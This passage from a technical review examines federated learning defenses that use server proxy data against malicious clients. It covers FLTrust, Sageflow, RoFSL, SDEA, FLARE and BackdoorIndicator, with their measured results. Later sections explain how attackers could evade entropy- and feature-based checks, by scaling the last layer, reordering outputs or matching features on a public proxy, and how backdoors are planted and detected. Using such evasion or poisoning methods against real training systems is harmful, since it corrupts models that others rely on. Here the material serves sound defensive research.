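plus a term that vanishes exponentially. R is the size of the parameter space, M the largest gradient length, S the batch size, η a smoothness constant and ‖f‖∞ the largest possible loss. The first two terms shrink as training goes on, but the last one stays. A second theorem covers a malicious share that changes from round to round, and its last term is the same. So neither longer training nor more honest clients can lower the floor that the proxy sets. Because of the square root, the server would have to cut the divergence to a quarter to halve that floor.

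Pan and colleagues calculate the bound for their medical data. With a divergence of 0.16 and a largest loss of 0.23, the floor is 0.13, and the resulting curve roughly follows the measured training loss. Both inputs are doubtful. The figure of 0.23 is (ln 10)/10, but under the usual cross-entropy loss, a uniform guess among ten classes already has a loss of ln 10, or 2.30, and the loss for a confident wrong answer has no upper limit. Using 2.30 raises the floor to 1.30, more than half the loss from uniform guessing.

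Pan and colleagues report the divergence as 0.16 in the appendix, as about 0.1 in the discussion and as "at the scale of" 0.01 beside the theorem. They estimated it by training a classifier on each dataset and comparing the classifiers' outputs at random points. This method detects whether two datasets lead to classifiers that label inputs the same way, but it can miss a difference in the datasets' inputs. It also requires the clients' data.

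The experiments cover four tasks, but only two of them involve outside data. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, all clients shared one training set and the server used a random batch of it, which makes these tests of matched data. The other two tasks were:

- **Yelp.** Ten clients each held 20,000 restaurant reviews from one of the ten US states with the most reviews, and the model had to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The server's reviews came from a region outside those ten states.
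- **Healthcare.** Fifty clients each held 20,000 treatment descriptions from one state's hospitals, and the model had to pick one of ten types of healthcare provider. The server's descriptions came from Alaska. Since the fifty clients came from fifty different states, Alaska may even have been one of them.

For each task, the server had a pool of 1,000 outside examples and used fewer than ten of them. These examples differ only slightly from the clients' data. A review from another region, for instance, probably differs from the clients' reviews about as much as those reviews differ from one another. The same pretrained language model also turned every text into a list of 1,024 numbers before training, which may have removed some of the remaining difference.

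With half of the clients malicious, GAAvernor kept accuracy on Yelp above 80%, compared with 84.5% without an attack. Krum and a rule based on the geometric median did no better than guessing. The results were similar with 70% malicious clients. However, the attack was crude, since each malicious client sent a vector in which every number was almost exactly 0.5. For the healthcare model, which has 33,130 parameters, such a vector has a length of about 91, while the honest gradients that Pan and colleagues measured had an average length of 0.36. A server could have rejected these uploads by checking their length, without any data.

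The attack was crude, which may also explain why so little data was enough. When Pan and colleagues varied the server's set from 1 to 1,000 examples, final accuracy on Yelp stayed close to its best value even with a single review, although training was slower and less steady. One review has only one label, so it can hardly represent the task, but the server can still use it to detect that an enormous constant vector makes the model worse.

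A better test of a public proxy uses attackers who know where the server's data came from. In this test, the malicious clients sent gradients designed to lower the loss on the server's full pool while raising it on the clients' own data. Accuracy was about 82% on Yelp and 65% on Healthcare, compared with 84.5% and 73.1% without an attack. The attack and the gap between the data sources together account for these drops of about 2.5 and 8 points. These attackers were much like someone who has downloaded a public proxy but doesn't know which ten examples the server drew from it. Pan and colleagues concede that an attacker who knew the exact examples could gain the agent's full trust.

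Missing classes in the server's data did little harm. The healthcare model still reached around 75% under attack when five of the ten provider types were absent. That is higher than the unattacked model's 73.1%, so differences of a point or two are probably not meaningful in these experiments.

Pan and colleagues never ran Yelp or Healthcare with server data from the clients' own states, so the effect of the mismatch alone is unknown. Their reward can also fail when the server's data matches the clients' data. In one such run on MNIST, the clients' weights and the model's accuracy swung widely. Follow-up measurements showed that honest and malicious gradients on MNIST earned similar rewards.

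### Three substitutes for MNIST digits

Huang and colleagues tested FLTrust and Sageflow with a much wider gap between the proxy and the clients' data. The clients trained on MNIST digits, and the server's labelled digits came from USPS (postal addresses), SVHN (house numbers) or SYN (synthetic images). To make the clients differ, they drew each client's class mix from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random proportions. Smaller values of its parameter make the clients more uneven.

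The test included six attacks. In pair flipping, malicious clients change half of their labels to one particular wrong class, and in symmetric flipping they change half to random wrong classes. The random noise attack replaces the model's parameters with noise. The other three, A Little Is Enough, Min-Max and Min-Sum, add distortions small enough to keep a malicious update near the honest ones. The table gives test accuracy in percent with 20% malicious clients and a skew parameter of 0.5.

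| Method and proxy | Pair flipping | Symmetric flipping | Random noise | A Little Is Enough | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust, USPS | 11.35 | 70.21 | 11.35 | 36.20 | 64.46 | 11.35 |
| FLTrust, SVHN | 79.80 | 85.11 | 72.79 | 11.35 | 11.35 | 92.18 |
| FLTrust, SYN | 65.81 | 83.14 | 78.30 | 96.69 | 84.01 | 87.86 |
| Sageflow, USPS | 98.88 | 98.08 | 99.30 | 99.32 | 99.32 | 99.31 |
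| Sageflow, SVHN | 99.16 | 98.78 | 99.28 | 99.32 | 99.27 | 99.26 |
| Sageflow, SYN | 99.16 | 92.57 | 99.06 | 99.13 | 99.18 | 99.15 |

The 11.35% accuracy that recurs in these FLTrust runs is exactly what a model scores if it predicts "one" for every image, because 1,135 of the 10,000 digits in MNIST's test set are ones. FLTrust's final model in these runs had therefore learned nothing.

USPS did the most harm as a proxy, even though it looks the most like MNIST, with handwritten digits on a plain background. FLTrust's average accuracy over the six attacks was 34% with USPS, 59% with SVHN and 83% with SYN. Huang and colleagues also varied the skew and the share of malicious clients, which gives 24 combinations for each proxy. With USPS, 12 of the 24 runs ended at 11.35% or at 9.80%, the accuracy from always answering "zero". Four runs with SVHN and none with SYN ended at either value.

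The experiment does not explain this order. These models gave the same answer for every input, whereas a model whose FLTrust training stalls because the proxy is too easy should keep what it has already learned. Class imbalance does not clearly explain the order either, since USPS has slightly more zeros and ones, but the house numbers are also uneven. Visual similarity to the clients' data was a poor predictor of how well a proxy worked in FLTrust.

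Some of the variation must be noise. Huang and colleagues used one fixed random seed, and several results move in the wrong direction. With USPS, raising the share of malicious clients from 20% to 40% lifted FLTrust's average from 34% to 47%. With SVHN under symmetric flipping, the same change raised accuracy from 85% to 97%. The figure 70.44% appears for both USPS and SVHN under pair flipping with 40% malicious clients, which may be a copying error. A single bad run could explain any one cell, but it could hardly explain collapses in 12 of the 24 cells.

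Sageflow's performance barely dropped with the same images and labels. Its lowest result in all 72 runs was 92.57%, with SYN under symmetric flipping, and every result below 98% came under that attack. Its entropy filter may explain this. A model that has accurately learned symmetrically flipped labels gives the right class a probability of 0.5 and spreads the rest over nine others, for an entropy of 1.79. An honest model may have similar entropy on unfamiliar synthetic digits, in which case the filter can't separate the two. The damage stays limited because the malicious model still gives the right class the highest probability.

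Huang and colleagues cite this drop as evidence that a large domain gap hurts proxy methods. They report 96.70% with SVHN and 89.51% with SYN in their text, but 98.78% and 92.57% in their table. The drop is similar in both, at about seven points in the text and six in the table.

The study has no run in which FLTrust or Sageflow used MNIST images on the server, so we can't tell how much of FLTrust's failure came from the proxies. FLTrust did well on MNIST with matched root data in experiments by Cao and colleagues, which suggests that the proxies were at least partly to blame, but those experiments used different clients, attacks and training settings. However, Xie, Zhang and colleagues found FLTrust's training unstable even with server data from the clients' own collection. Multi-Krum, a variant of Krum that uses no server data, also ended at 11.35% under four of the six attacks in the table's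 setting, so this kind of collapse can happen without a bad proxy.

Sageflow's good results show that a foreign proxy did it little harm, but not that the proxy contributed much. MNIST is an easy task, the attackers were always a minority, and two rules that use no server data also did well in the same setting. The geometric median reached between 97.8% and 99.0%, and a rule that looks for outliers among the updates stayed above 98.4% even with 40% malicious clients. None of the six attacks simply reverses the gradient, which is the attack that defeated Sageflow on very uneven clients in the tests by Xie, Zhang and colleagues.

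### Photographs from another library, with one class missing

A proxy has more to prove when malicious clients are the majority, because rules that only compare updates must then fail. Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, tested this case with outside photographs. Their method, RoFSL, uses the server's data twice: to filter client updates and to train the shared model a little in every round. It works as follows:

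1. The server filters the client updates with one of two rules. The angle filter keeps every update whose cosine with the server's own descent direction is at least zero. The loss filter ranks the updates by a score like that of Zeno++, including the penalty for length, and discards the lower half.
2. The server combines the remaining updates with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. It can withstand corruption of up to half of its inputs.
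3. If the combined update is longer than a fixed limit, the server shortens it.
4. The server trains the resulting model for two passes over its own data. A weight γ controls the strength of this step.

In an experiment by Mai and colleagues, the clients held CIFAR-10 photographs and the server held 900 images from STL-10, a collection drawn from ImageNet, with 100 for each of nine classes. STL-10 has no frogs, so the proxy had a missing class as well as a domain gap. Even after a search over training settings, the best model trained on the server's data alone reached only about 22% accuracy. The small number of images must explain some of this weakness, but a run on 900 CIFAR-10 images would have been needed to tell how much.

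In each of 1,500 rounds, 20 of the 1,000 clients took part. Half of the malicious clients reversed their updates and multiplied them by up to ten. The other half trained on labels shifted by one class. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, for clients with moderately uneven data (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3). "Light training" means γ = 0.05.

| Malicious clients | No use of server data | Angle filter only | Loss filter only | Light training only | Angle filter and light training | Loss filter and light training |
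|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.82 | 69.28 | 71.72 | 74.10 | 72.85 | 71.63 |
| 30% | 66.12 | 43.18 | 56.56 | 66.32 | 67.34 | 70.27 |
| 60% | 8.98 | 13.11 | 9.87 | 9.27 | 10.94 | 53.58 |

With 60% malicious clients, neither the loss filter nor the training alone raised the model above guessing, but together they brought its accuracy to 53.58%. Since the server's images alone support only about 22%, most of that accuracy must have come from honest clients that the filter let through. When no clients are malicious, the combination lowers accuracy by only about two points. When the clients' data was more uneven (a parameter of 0.1), the best accuracy with 60% malicious clients was 44.60%.

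With 30% of clients malicious, however, filtering on its own lowered accuracy by about 10 points with the loss filter and 23 with the angle filter, compared with not using the server's data at all. Mai and colleagues explain this by the geometric median, which already copes with a malicious minority. Suppose 6 of the 20 clients in a round are malicious, a share the median can handle. The loss filter discards ten updates however many are malicious, so even a perfect filter throws away four honest ones. If it discards seven honest and three malicious updates, the malicious share is still 30% but half the information is lost. If it discards nine honest and one malicious, five of each remain and the median can fail.

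A filter must do better than chance to avoid raising the share of malicious updates, and a domain gap makes that harder. The honest updates it rejects are also unlikely to be a random selection. If a client's photographs are mostly of frogs, its updates will rarely lower the loss on a server set without frogs, so the client will probably rank low repeatedly.

It is less certain why the loss filter needs the training step. When 60% of all clients are malicious, they outnumber the honest ones in about three quarters of the rounds. Some harmful updates will get past any filter, and once they have badly damaged the model, the gradient the server computes on it is no longer a useful reference. A little honest training each round may keep the model where the gradients on STL-10 and CIFAR-10 still broadly agree. Mai and colleagues describe the server as an additional honest learner that corrects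 the combined update. Strengthening this correction can lower accuracy. With 60% malicious clients, accuracy fell from 53.58% to 39.82% as γ rose from 0.05 to 2, presumably because the model was fitting the server's photographs too closely.

The rule that combines the surviving updates matters as much as the filter. When Mai and colleagues replaced the geometric median with plain averaging and left out the server training, their method became similar to Zeno++. With 30% malicious clients, its accuracy was about 11% to 12%, compared with 56.56% for the same filter followed by the median. This is the closest thing to a test of Zeno++ on a foreign proxy, but it omits Zeno++'s rescaling of each update to the length of the server's gradient, which matters here because the attackers inflated their updates.

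The angle filter can also stop training altogether. This happened in a second experiment, where the clients held handwritten characters from the EMNIST collection and the server characters rendered in a computer font. With 30% malicious clients, raising γ from 0.05 to 0.5 lowered accuracy from 83.73% to 35.05%. Even without attackers, accuracy fell from 85.13% to 68.39%. According to Mai and colleagues, the server's training had pulled the model into a trap, a point that suits the server's data so well that the filter rejects the clients' updates. An honest update that improves the reading of handwriting moves the model away from its fit to the font, so its cosine with the server's gradient is negative and the filter discards it. If the filter discards every client's update, the model stays where it is, and the server's next training step only reinforces its fit to the font. The loss filter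 cannot stall in this way because it always keeps half of the updates.

Like the studies by Pan and Huang and their colleagues, this one does not compare its proxy with matched server data. The attackers also did not use the server's images, although anyone can download STL-10. The 53.58% figure therefore applies to attackers who ignore the proxy.

### A proxy whose labels mean something else

Only one of these studies, *Practical Differentially Private and Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), reports results for both matched and foreign data, and its foreign data were extremely unsuitable. The study combined protection against malicious clients with differential privacy, in which each client adds random noise to its upload so that the upload reveals little about any single training example.

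The server first checks whether each upload has the length and spread of values that the prescribed noise should produce. It then computes the inner product of the upload and a gradient computed on the server's own data. A high score means that the two point in a similar direction. The server adds up these scores over the rounds and accepts the highest-ranking clients, up to the assumed share of honest ones. It needs only two labelled examples per class, or 20 images for MNIST.

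In the main experiments, those examples came from the same collection as the clients' data. In a supplementary test, Xiang and colleagues took them from KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in ten classes. The table compares accuracy under label flipping at the same privacy level. The test in the matched column is harder because it has the most malicious clients.

| Clients' data | Matched, 60% malicious | KMNIST, 20% malicious | KMNIST, 40% malicious |
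|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 96% | 7% | 1% |
| Tissue images | 74% | 9% | 7% |
| Clothing | 80% | 6% | 2% |
| USPS digits | 86% | 8% | 4% |

Under the other two attacks tested, accuracy with KMNIST was between 9% and 20%. Guessing among ten equally common classes would give 10%.

A score of 1% is much worse than guessing, so the model had probably learned the malicious clients' flipped labels. These clients had replaced each digit's label l with 9 − l, so that a three became a six. If the model did learn those labels, the server had ranked malicious uploads above honest ones, even though the attackers were a minority.

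Xiang and colleagues conclude that the server's data must come from the same data space as the clients', but their experiment doesn't support so broad a claim. KMNIST differs from MNIST in what its labels mean as well as in its images, and the server treated the labels as equivalent. Label 3 in KMNIST marks the character "tsu", so a gradient computed from these pairs pushes the digit model to classify a "tsu" as a three, which has no bearing on whether a client is honest. The test shows that labels with an unrelated meaning ruin the method. It doesn't show how well USPS digits would have worked for MNIST clients, which Xiang and colleagues could easily have tested because they used both datasets. They do acknowledge that a more similar dataset might give positive results.

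Newer papers have added little evidence of this kind. *FL-OA* (2026), a proposal for outsourcing the checks to an auditor, acknowledges that in practice the root data differ in distribution from the devices' data. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) tested its method on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with 2,000 to 6,000 server images. It also corrupted up to 10% of the server's images and, separately, removed three classes. These tests varied the amount, quality and class mix of the server's data, but not its source. *FedGraM* (2025) drew its server data at random from the clients' pooled examples.

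### Gap size and scoring rule

The most reliable comparisons come from experiments that tested two rules with the same proxy. On USPS, FLTrust collapsed in half of its runs, while Sageflow lost almost nothing. On STL-10, with a malicious majority and light training, the loss filter scored about 43 points higher than the angle filter. Swapping one digit proxy for another changed Sageflow's average by about one point and FLTrust's by almost 50. The order of FLTrust's results, however, contradicts any obvious ranking of the gaps between the proxies and the clients' data. SYN was FLTrust's best proxy and Sageflow's worst. As long as the labels are correct for the task, the choice of rule seems to matter more than the size of the gap, and a proxy that suits one rule can be a bad choice for another.

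This may be largely because FLTrust and the angle filter compare each client with a fixed limit, a cosine of zero, while Sageflow and the loss filter mainly compare clients with one another. Suppose that with matched data three honest clients have cosines of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and two malicious ones have −0.2 and −0.3. A proxy from a different source that lowers every cosine by 0.45 leaves the honest clients at 0.05, −0.05 and −0.15 and the malicious ones at −0.65 and −0.75. A cutoff at zero now rejects two of the three honest clients. A rule that keeps the three highest scores still keeps all three honest clients, because a ranking is affected only when the proxy changes the order of the scores.

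The experiments fit this explanation but don't prove it. The loss filter also penalises long updates, which must have helped against attackers who inflated theirs tenfold. Sageflow's entropy filter also has a fixed limit, and Sageflow's weakest results came under the attack that this filter is least able to detect. A drawback of ranking is that the server must decide in advance how many clients to keep. If it keeps half and 60% are malicious, even a perfect ranking lets some of them in, so the server still has to combine the remaining updates with a robust rule such as the geometric median.

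No rule works if the proxy's labels are wrong for the task. The server of Xiang and colleagues also ranks its clients, and it ranked them in the wrong order when it used KMNIST. It is therefore more important for a labelled proxy to have labels with the right meaning than inputs that look similar. With a suitable rule, a server may be able to use house numbers instead of handwriting, but it should not score clients using the labels of characters from another script.

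## Unlabelled public data when the classes do not match

When a public dataset's labels do not match the model's classes, the server can discard the labels and keep the images. It then cannot compute the usual loss for an image, −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the model gives to the correct class y. For example, a model that sorts photographs into ten classes such as cat, ship and truck has no output for "pedestrian", so p(y) does not exist for a photograph of one. The model still produces ten probabilities for each image, so the server can measure how confident the predictions are and how much they vary from image to image. It can also compare the internal features that different clients' models compute.

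Huang and colleagues proposed Self-Driven Entropy Aggregation (SDEA), which uses confidence and variety, and needs no labels. They call the public data "random" because the images need not be related to the task.

### Confidence on unfamiliar images

SDEA assumes that honestly trained networks are overconfident even on images unrelated to their task, while an untargeted attack makes a model's predictions uncertain. Huang and colleagues tested this by training clients on CIFAR-10 photographs and measuring the entropy of their predictions on public images from Tiny-ImageNet. With ten classes, entropy is at most 2.30. Seven honest clients had entropies between 0.85 and 1.46, and two clients that had added noise to their models had 2.03 and 2.08. The results were almost the same when the two attackers had trained on randomly flipped labels. The gap between the least confident honest client and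 the attackers was about as large as the range among the honest clients.

Some theory supports the first half of the assumption. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that ReLU networks, a very common type, are almost always highly confident far from their training data. Such a network is linear within each region of its input space, so as an input moves further out, the gap between the top class score and the rest usually grows. Because this follows from the network's form, it would apply to many damaged models too. It is also unclear whether an ordinary photograph is far enough away for the argument to apply, so SDEA's premise rests mainly on the measurements. Hein and colleagues also developed a training technique that suppresses this overconfidence, and SDEA might wrongly treat honest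 clients as damaged if they used it.

### Entropy, variety and learned weights

Suppose a model has three classes. If it gives an image the probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), the entropy is

H = −(0.90 log 0.90 + 0.05 log 0.05 + 0.05 log 0.05) ≈ 0.39

SDEA's first term is the average entropy of the model's outputs over a batch of public images, and lower is better. If a damaged model outputs (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) for an image, the entropy is 1.08, close to the three-class maximum of 1.10.

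With non-IID clients this term alone favours the wrong models. A client whose photographs are nearly all cats may call every public image a cat, with probabilities of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and an entropy of only 0.11. SDEA therefore adds a second term, which rewards variety across the batch. It averages the predictions Pᵢ for all B images into one distribution P̄ and subtracts the entropy of that average:

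L = (1/B) Σ H(Pᵢ) − H(P̄)

The table applies this to a batch of three images. The first model puts each image in a different class with high confidence, while each of the other two gives the same output for all three images.

| Model | Average entropy | Entropy of the average | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, varied data | 0.39 | 1.10 | −0.70 |
| Honest, almost all cats | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Damaged | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0 |

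Huang and colleagues also divide both entropies by the number of classes. This changes the scale of L but not which model has the lowest L.

Like SmartFL, SDEA learns one weight per client for merging the models, rather than computing L for each client separately. It runs the merged model on a batch of 64 public images and adjusts the weights to lower L. After 20 passes, clients that make the merged model's predictions less certain should have small weights.

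The honest weights may still be very uneven, and the imbalance can build up over the rounds. To correct this, a clustering step links each weight to its nearest neighbour and treats the group with the lowest average as malicious. Clients in that group keep their small weights, and the remaining weight is divided equally among the other clients. Weights of 0.40, 0.25, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.04 become 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04. When no client is malicious, this step may penalise honest clients with unusual data. The experiments don't measure this effect because every run included attackers.

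### Results on CIFAR-10

The main test had ten clients, two or four of them malicious, and used the six attacks from the digit experiments described earlier. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the attacks, with Tiny-ImageNet as the public data. A smaller skew parameter means the data is spread more unevenly across clients. Only SDEA uses server data. DnC looks for outliers along the directions in which the updates vary most.

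| Method | 20% malicious, skew 0.5 | 20%, skew 0.3 | 40%, skew 0.5 | 40%, skew 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDEA | 67.7 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 60.9 |
| DnC | 64.6 | 64.2 | 60.1 | 60.5 |
| Geometric median | 63.3 | 63.1 | 33.7 | 29.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 55.8 | 51.4 | 52.9 | 52.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 58.3 | 51.6 | 24.5 | 29.2 |

Doubling the number of attackers from two to four lowers SDEA's accuracy by 4.5 points at a skew of 0.5 and by 6.3 points at 0.3. The effect of the first two attackers is unknown because every run included attackers.

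SDEA leads DnC by about three points in the first three settings and has no lead in the hardest one. Some of that three-point lead could be noise. Each result comes from a single random seed, as in the digit experiments, and Huang and colleagues report accuracies of 67.47% in one table and 69.29% in another for what appears to be the same SDEA configuration under the Min-Max attack. SDEA's advantage over the geometric median with 40% malicious clients is far too large to be explained by such noise. SDEA also did well on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but the best rules without server data were usually within a point or two.

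The researchers then tested SDEA with parts removed, using 20% malicious clients and a skew of 0.5. The averages below are given separately for the two label-flipping attacks and the four attacks that tamper with the model's parameters.

| Parts in use | Label flipping | Parameter attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 37.7 | 34.2 |
| Variety | 62.4 | 11.3 |
| Confidence and variety | 51.3 | 52.9 |
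| Confidence and clustering | 60.8 | 54.5 |
| Variety and clustering | 67.1 | 28.3 |
| All three | 66.8 | 68.2 |

Confidence alone does worse than the trimmed mean, which needs no data. Variety alone fails against the parameter attacks, probably because a model that spreads its probability evenly over all classes for every image gets the highest variety score. Using both terms penalizes such a model, as well as one that confidently predicts the same class for every image.

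Against label flipping, though, adding the confidence term to the other two parts makes no measurable difference. The method's central premise therefore seems to matter only for attacks on the parameters.

Accuracy also depended on the clustering method. With K-means, a standard alternative, it was roughly two to seven points lower in every case. DBSCAN, which groups points by density, did slightly better under label flipping, but its accuracy fell to 33.93% under Min-Max.

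### Which unrelated images work

Huang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with three other public datasets. Averaged over the six attacks, accuracy was 67.7% with Tiny-ImageNet, 67.6% with Market1501 (photographs of pedestrians), 64.9% with SVHN house numbers and 63.4% with SYN synthetic digits. Accuracy was about three to four points lower with the digit sets than with the other two. That drop is small compared with FLTrust's collapses, but it removes SDEA's advantage over DnC, which reached 64.6% without any images.

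Market1501 is the most informative of the four because it shows pedestrians, and CIFAR-10 has no class for people. Tiny-ImageNet is more closely related to CIFAR-10, since it includes cats, dogs, frogs and cars. Market1501 worked just as well, so similarity to the task seems to matter little. On MNIST, too, replacing postal digits with Tiny-ImageNet photographs lowered SDEA's average accuracy by only about 0.2 points, although that task may be too easy to show a difference.

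Huang and colleagues attribute the better results to more diverse images, an explanation the objective L supports. Suppose all the server's images were identical. Every prediction would equal the batch average, the two terms would cancel, and L would be zero whatever weights the clients had. The images can therefore help to separate clients only if the models respond differently to different images. Photographs of people in different clothes, light and surroundings may produce more varied responses than plain digits. SDEA's designers report that it also fails on meaningless images such as random noise. This may be the same problem, as a network trained on photographs probably responds similarly to all noise images. The explanation is plausible but untested, because only four datasets were compared and their variety was not measured.

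Batch size can matter more than the source of the images. When the researchers raised it from 64 to 1,024 images, accuracy rose by about two points under label flipping but fell from 67% to 50% under the Min-Max attack. A server operator who doesn't know which attack to expect can't choose the batch size to suit it.

### Attackers that send confident models

SDEA is not meant to stop backdoors. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a backdoored model can be as confident as an honest client's, because it behaves normally until the trigger appears. An untargeted attacker can also send a confident model, and none of the six attacks they tested was adapted to the entropy rule.

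The easiest way is to scale up the weights of the model's last layer. Multiplying all the class scores by 20 turns the damaged model's prediction of (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) into about (0.94, 0.06, 0.00). The entropy falls from 1.08 to 0.24, below the honest model's 0.39, but the model still picks the same classes.

Training on consistently wrong labels also works, because entropy does not depend on which class a probability belongs to. If an attacker reorders an honest model's outputs so that it classifies cats as dogs and dogs as frogs, the model is nearly always wrong but its L does not change. The label-flipping attackers in the experiments changed only half of their labels, which made the model's predictions less certain. Changing all of them by one fixed rule would avoid this uncertainty.

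Park and colleagues had already found in Sageflow that entropy does not reveal every attack. In their tests on clothing images, clients that reversed the sign of their updates had clearly higher entropy than honest ones, but clients that trained on poisoned data did not. Only the loss exposed the second group, and computing the loss requires labels. *Mitigating Malicious Attacks in Federated Learning via Confidence-aware Defense* (2024) builds a defense on the assumption that every type of attack makes a model less certain, which the Sageflow measurements contradict as a general rule.

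SDEA has some protection against reordered outputs because it scores the merged model. Suppose an honest model gives an image (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), a reordered one gives (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), and the two differ only in their last layer. Merged equally, they give about (0.45, 0.45, 0.11), with an entropy of 0.96. Either model alone has an entropy of 0.39, so SDEA will tend to favour one group of models over the other. If most clients are honest, the merged model starts closer to the honest models, and SDEA should usually favour those. If most are malicious and agree on the same reordering, it should favour the malicious models. SDEA would therefore need an honest majority against this attack, which server data was supposed to make unnecessary. Its tests included at most 40% malicious clients.

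### Comparing internal features

The last layer of a classifier takes as input a list of numbers, called features, that the earlier layers extract from the image. *FLARE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues) compares these features between clients. The server runs every client's model on the same ten or so images and records the features, 128 numbers per image in most experiments. For each pair of clients, it computes the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is small when two sets of feature lists look like samples from one distribution. For each model, the server then gives one vote to each client in the closest half. A model with v votes gets a weight proportional to eᵛ, so a model with six votes gets about 55 times the weight of a model with two.

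Counting votes makes collusion harder. Several attackers with almost identical features would have a very low average distance, but they can supply only as many votes as there are attackers. The method therefore assumes an honest majority.

FLARE's comparison needs no labels and could in principle run on any images. But the data FLARE uses are clean examples of one class from the task, which Wang and colleagues suggest getting from one or more trusted clients. The server also trains the initial model on these examples, so that honest clients will tend to agree about them. FLARE needs few images, with seven enough in one test, but they need to match the task. The experiments do not show that FLARE would work with a public proxy from another field.

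FLARE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 66.5% and 67.5% when three of ten clients ran untargeted attacks, against 67.0% without an attack. On tissue images it reached 76.4% and 77.5%, while FLTrust fell to about 11%. Wang and colleagues suspect that FLTrust's cosine similarity stops being meaningful in very large models. If FLTrust had to use the same ten images from one class, the skewed root data would be a simpler explanation. The clients in these tests had similar data. A separate non-IID test covered only backdoor attacks, and every client had at least eight of the ten classes, so it provides little evidence about clients with very uneven data.

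Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the defense and trained a backdoored model to keep its features close to those of honest models. FLARE failed to flag this attacker in two of the 20 rounds, but the backdoor did not work in those rounds either. However, the attacker matched features on its own training data, not on the server's images. If those images came from a public proxy dataset, the attacker could download them and match features on them directly.

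Reordered outputs are a problem here as well. Wang and colleagues prove that two models with the same last layer must give similar predictions for an image if their features for it are similar. They expect honest clients' last layers to be similar because all clients start from the same shared model, but a malicious client can change its last layer. If it reorders only that layer, its features remain identical to an honest model's, and the server would have to inspect the last layer separately to notice.

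## Detecting backdoors with unrelated public data

A model with a backdoor can be perfectly accurate on clean data. Ali, Nepal and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Guided Stateful Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Deep Learning*, express this as two conditions. Let f₊ be an honestly trained model, f₋ a backdoored one, τ the trigger and t the label the attacker wants. For a clean input x with the correct label y,

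f₋(x) ≈ f₊(x) ≈ y

f₋(x + τ) ≈ t, whereas f₊(x + τ) ≈ y

A validation set contains only clean inputs, so a backdoored model and a clean one have nearly the same accuracy and loss on it. More data or better-matched data would not change this. To detect the backdoor, the server would have to add the trigger to its images, but only the attacker knows the trigger.

FLTrust compares the directions of updates, which stopped the inflated backdoor updates in tests by Cao and colleagues but does little against an attacker who persists over many rounds. *TrojanDam* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve combinations of trigger and training method, with one malicious client taking part in each of 600 rounds. The attack success rate averaged 72% with FLTrust and 76% when the server only limited the length of updates.

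Looking for outliers among the updates has a similar weakness. Li and Dai tested FLAME, which groups similar updates and discards the rest. It detected every malicious update when the attacker used a learning rate of 0.055 and none at 0.01. When data is distributed unevenly across clients, honest updates can differ more from each other than from a malicious update trained at a low learning rate.

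The defenses below therefore examine how models respond to unfamiliar inputs. Their premise is that triggered images are out-of-distribution (OOD) relative to ordinary images of the target class. A car with a racing stripe looks nothing like a bird, so training a model to label it a bird changes how the model responds to other images that don't look like birds. Unrelated public images may reveal that change even though they don't contain the trigger.

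### How a later backdoor preserves an earlier one

Li and Dai developed BackdoorIndicator from an experiment with two backdoors in one CIFAR-10 model. The first made the model misclassify cars in front of striped walls, the second responded to a small pattern of pixels, and both had the same target label. The researchers trained the first backdoor into the model, then either added the second or continued with clean data only. The first backdoor soon faded on clean data but largely survived when the second was added, even though training no longer included the striped-wall images.

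This effect is visible only after a correction to the model's batch-normalisation layers. These layers, found in many image models, rescale their inputs using running averages of the data seen in training. The second backdoor shifts those averages, which makes the first one appear to fade. To correct for this, Li and Dai restored the averages from just before the switch.

Their explanation is that both backdoors map unfamiliar inputs to the same label, so training the second refreshes part of what the model learned from the first. Clean training refreshes only the ordinary classes. They caution that the effect may not hold for every pair of backdoors, and they have no theory that predicts when it will.

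### BackdoorIndicator step by step

The server plants a harmless backdoor of its own and checks whether a client's training preserved it. For a CIFAR-10 model, it works as follows:

1. The server takes 800 images from CIFAR-100, which shares no classes with CIFAR-10, and gives each a random label from the ten task classes.
2. At the start of each round, it trains the shared model on these images. This is the indicator task. A penalty keeps the model close to its previous state.
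3. It restores the batch-normalisation averages of the main task and sends the model to the clients.
4. The clients train. Honest training tends to erase the indicator, while a backdoor tends to preserve the part of it that has the same target label.
5. The server puts the indicator's averages into each returned model and measures accuracy separately for the images assigned to each label. If the highest of these accuracies exceeds 95%, it rejects the update.

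The random labels cover all ten classes because the server doesn't know which one an attacker will choose. For the same reason, it uses the highest accuracy instead of the average. A backdoor aimed at "bird" may preserve only the images labelled "bird", about 80 of the 800.

Li and Dai tested the method with 100 clients, ten per round, and very uneven data. The table shows the results, in percentages, for one malicious client that joined every round from round 1,200 and used ordinary backdoor training.

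| Trigger | Malicious updates rejected | Honest updates rejected | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, BackdoorIndicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel pattern | 99.2 | 15.0 | 78.3 | 15.5 |
| Faint noise over the image | 83.9 | 25.0 | 79.5 | 7.2 |
| Striped wall behind a car | 86.4 | 23.9 | 83.2 | 0.0 |
| Rare, atypical images | 73.2 | 23.3 | 49.4 | 12.1 |

The method does not need an honest majority. When 60% of the clients in every round were malicious, it rejected 94% of malicious updates, and the attack success rate was 6%. It was weaker early in training. The worst case was an attack that began at round 400 and targeted images of cars in front of striped walls. The method rejected only 17% of malicious updates there, though that attack had little success even without a defense.

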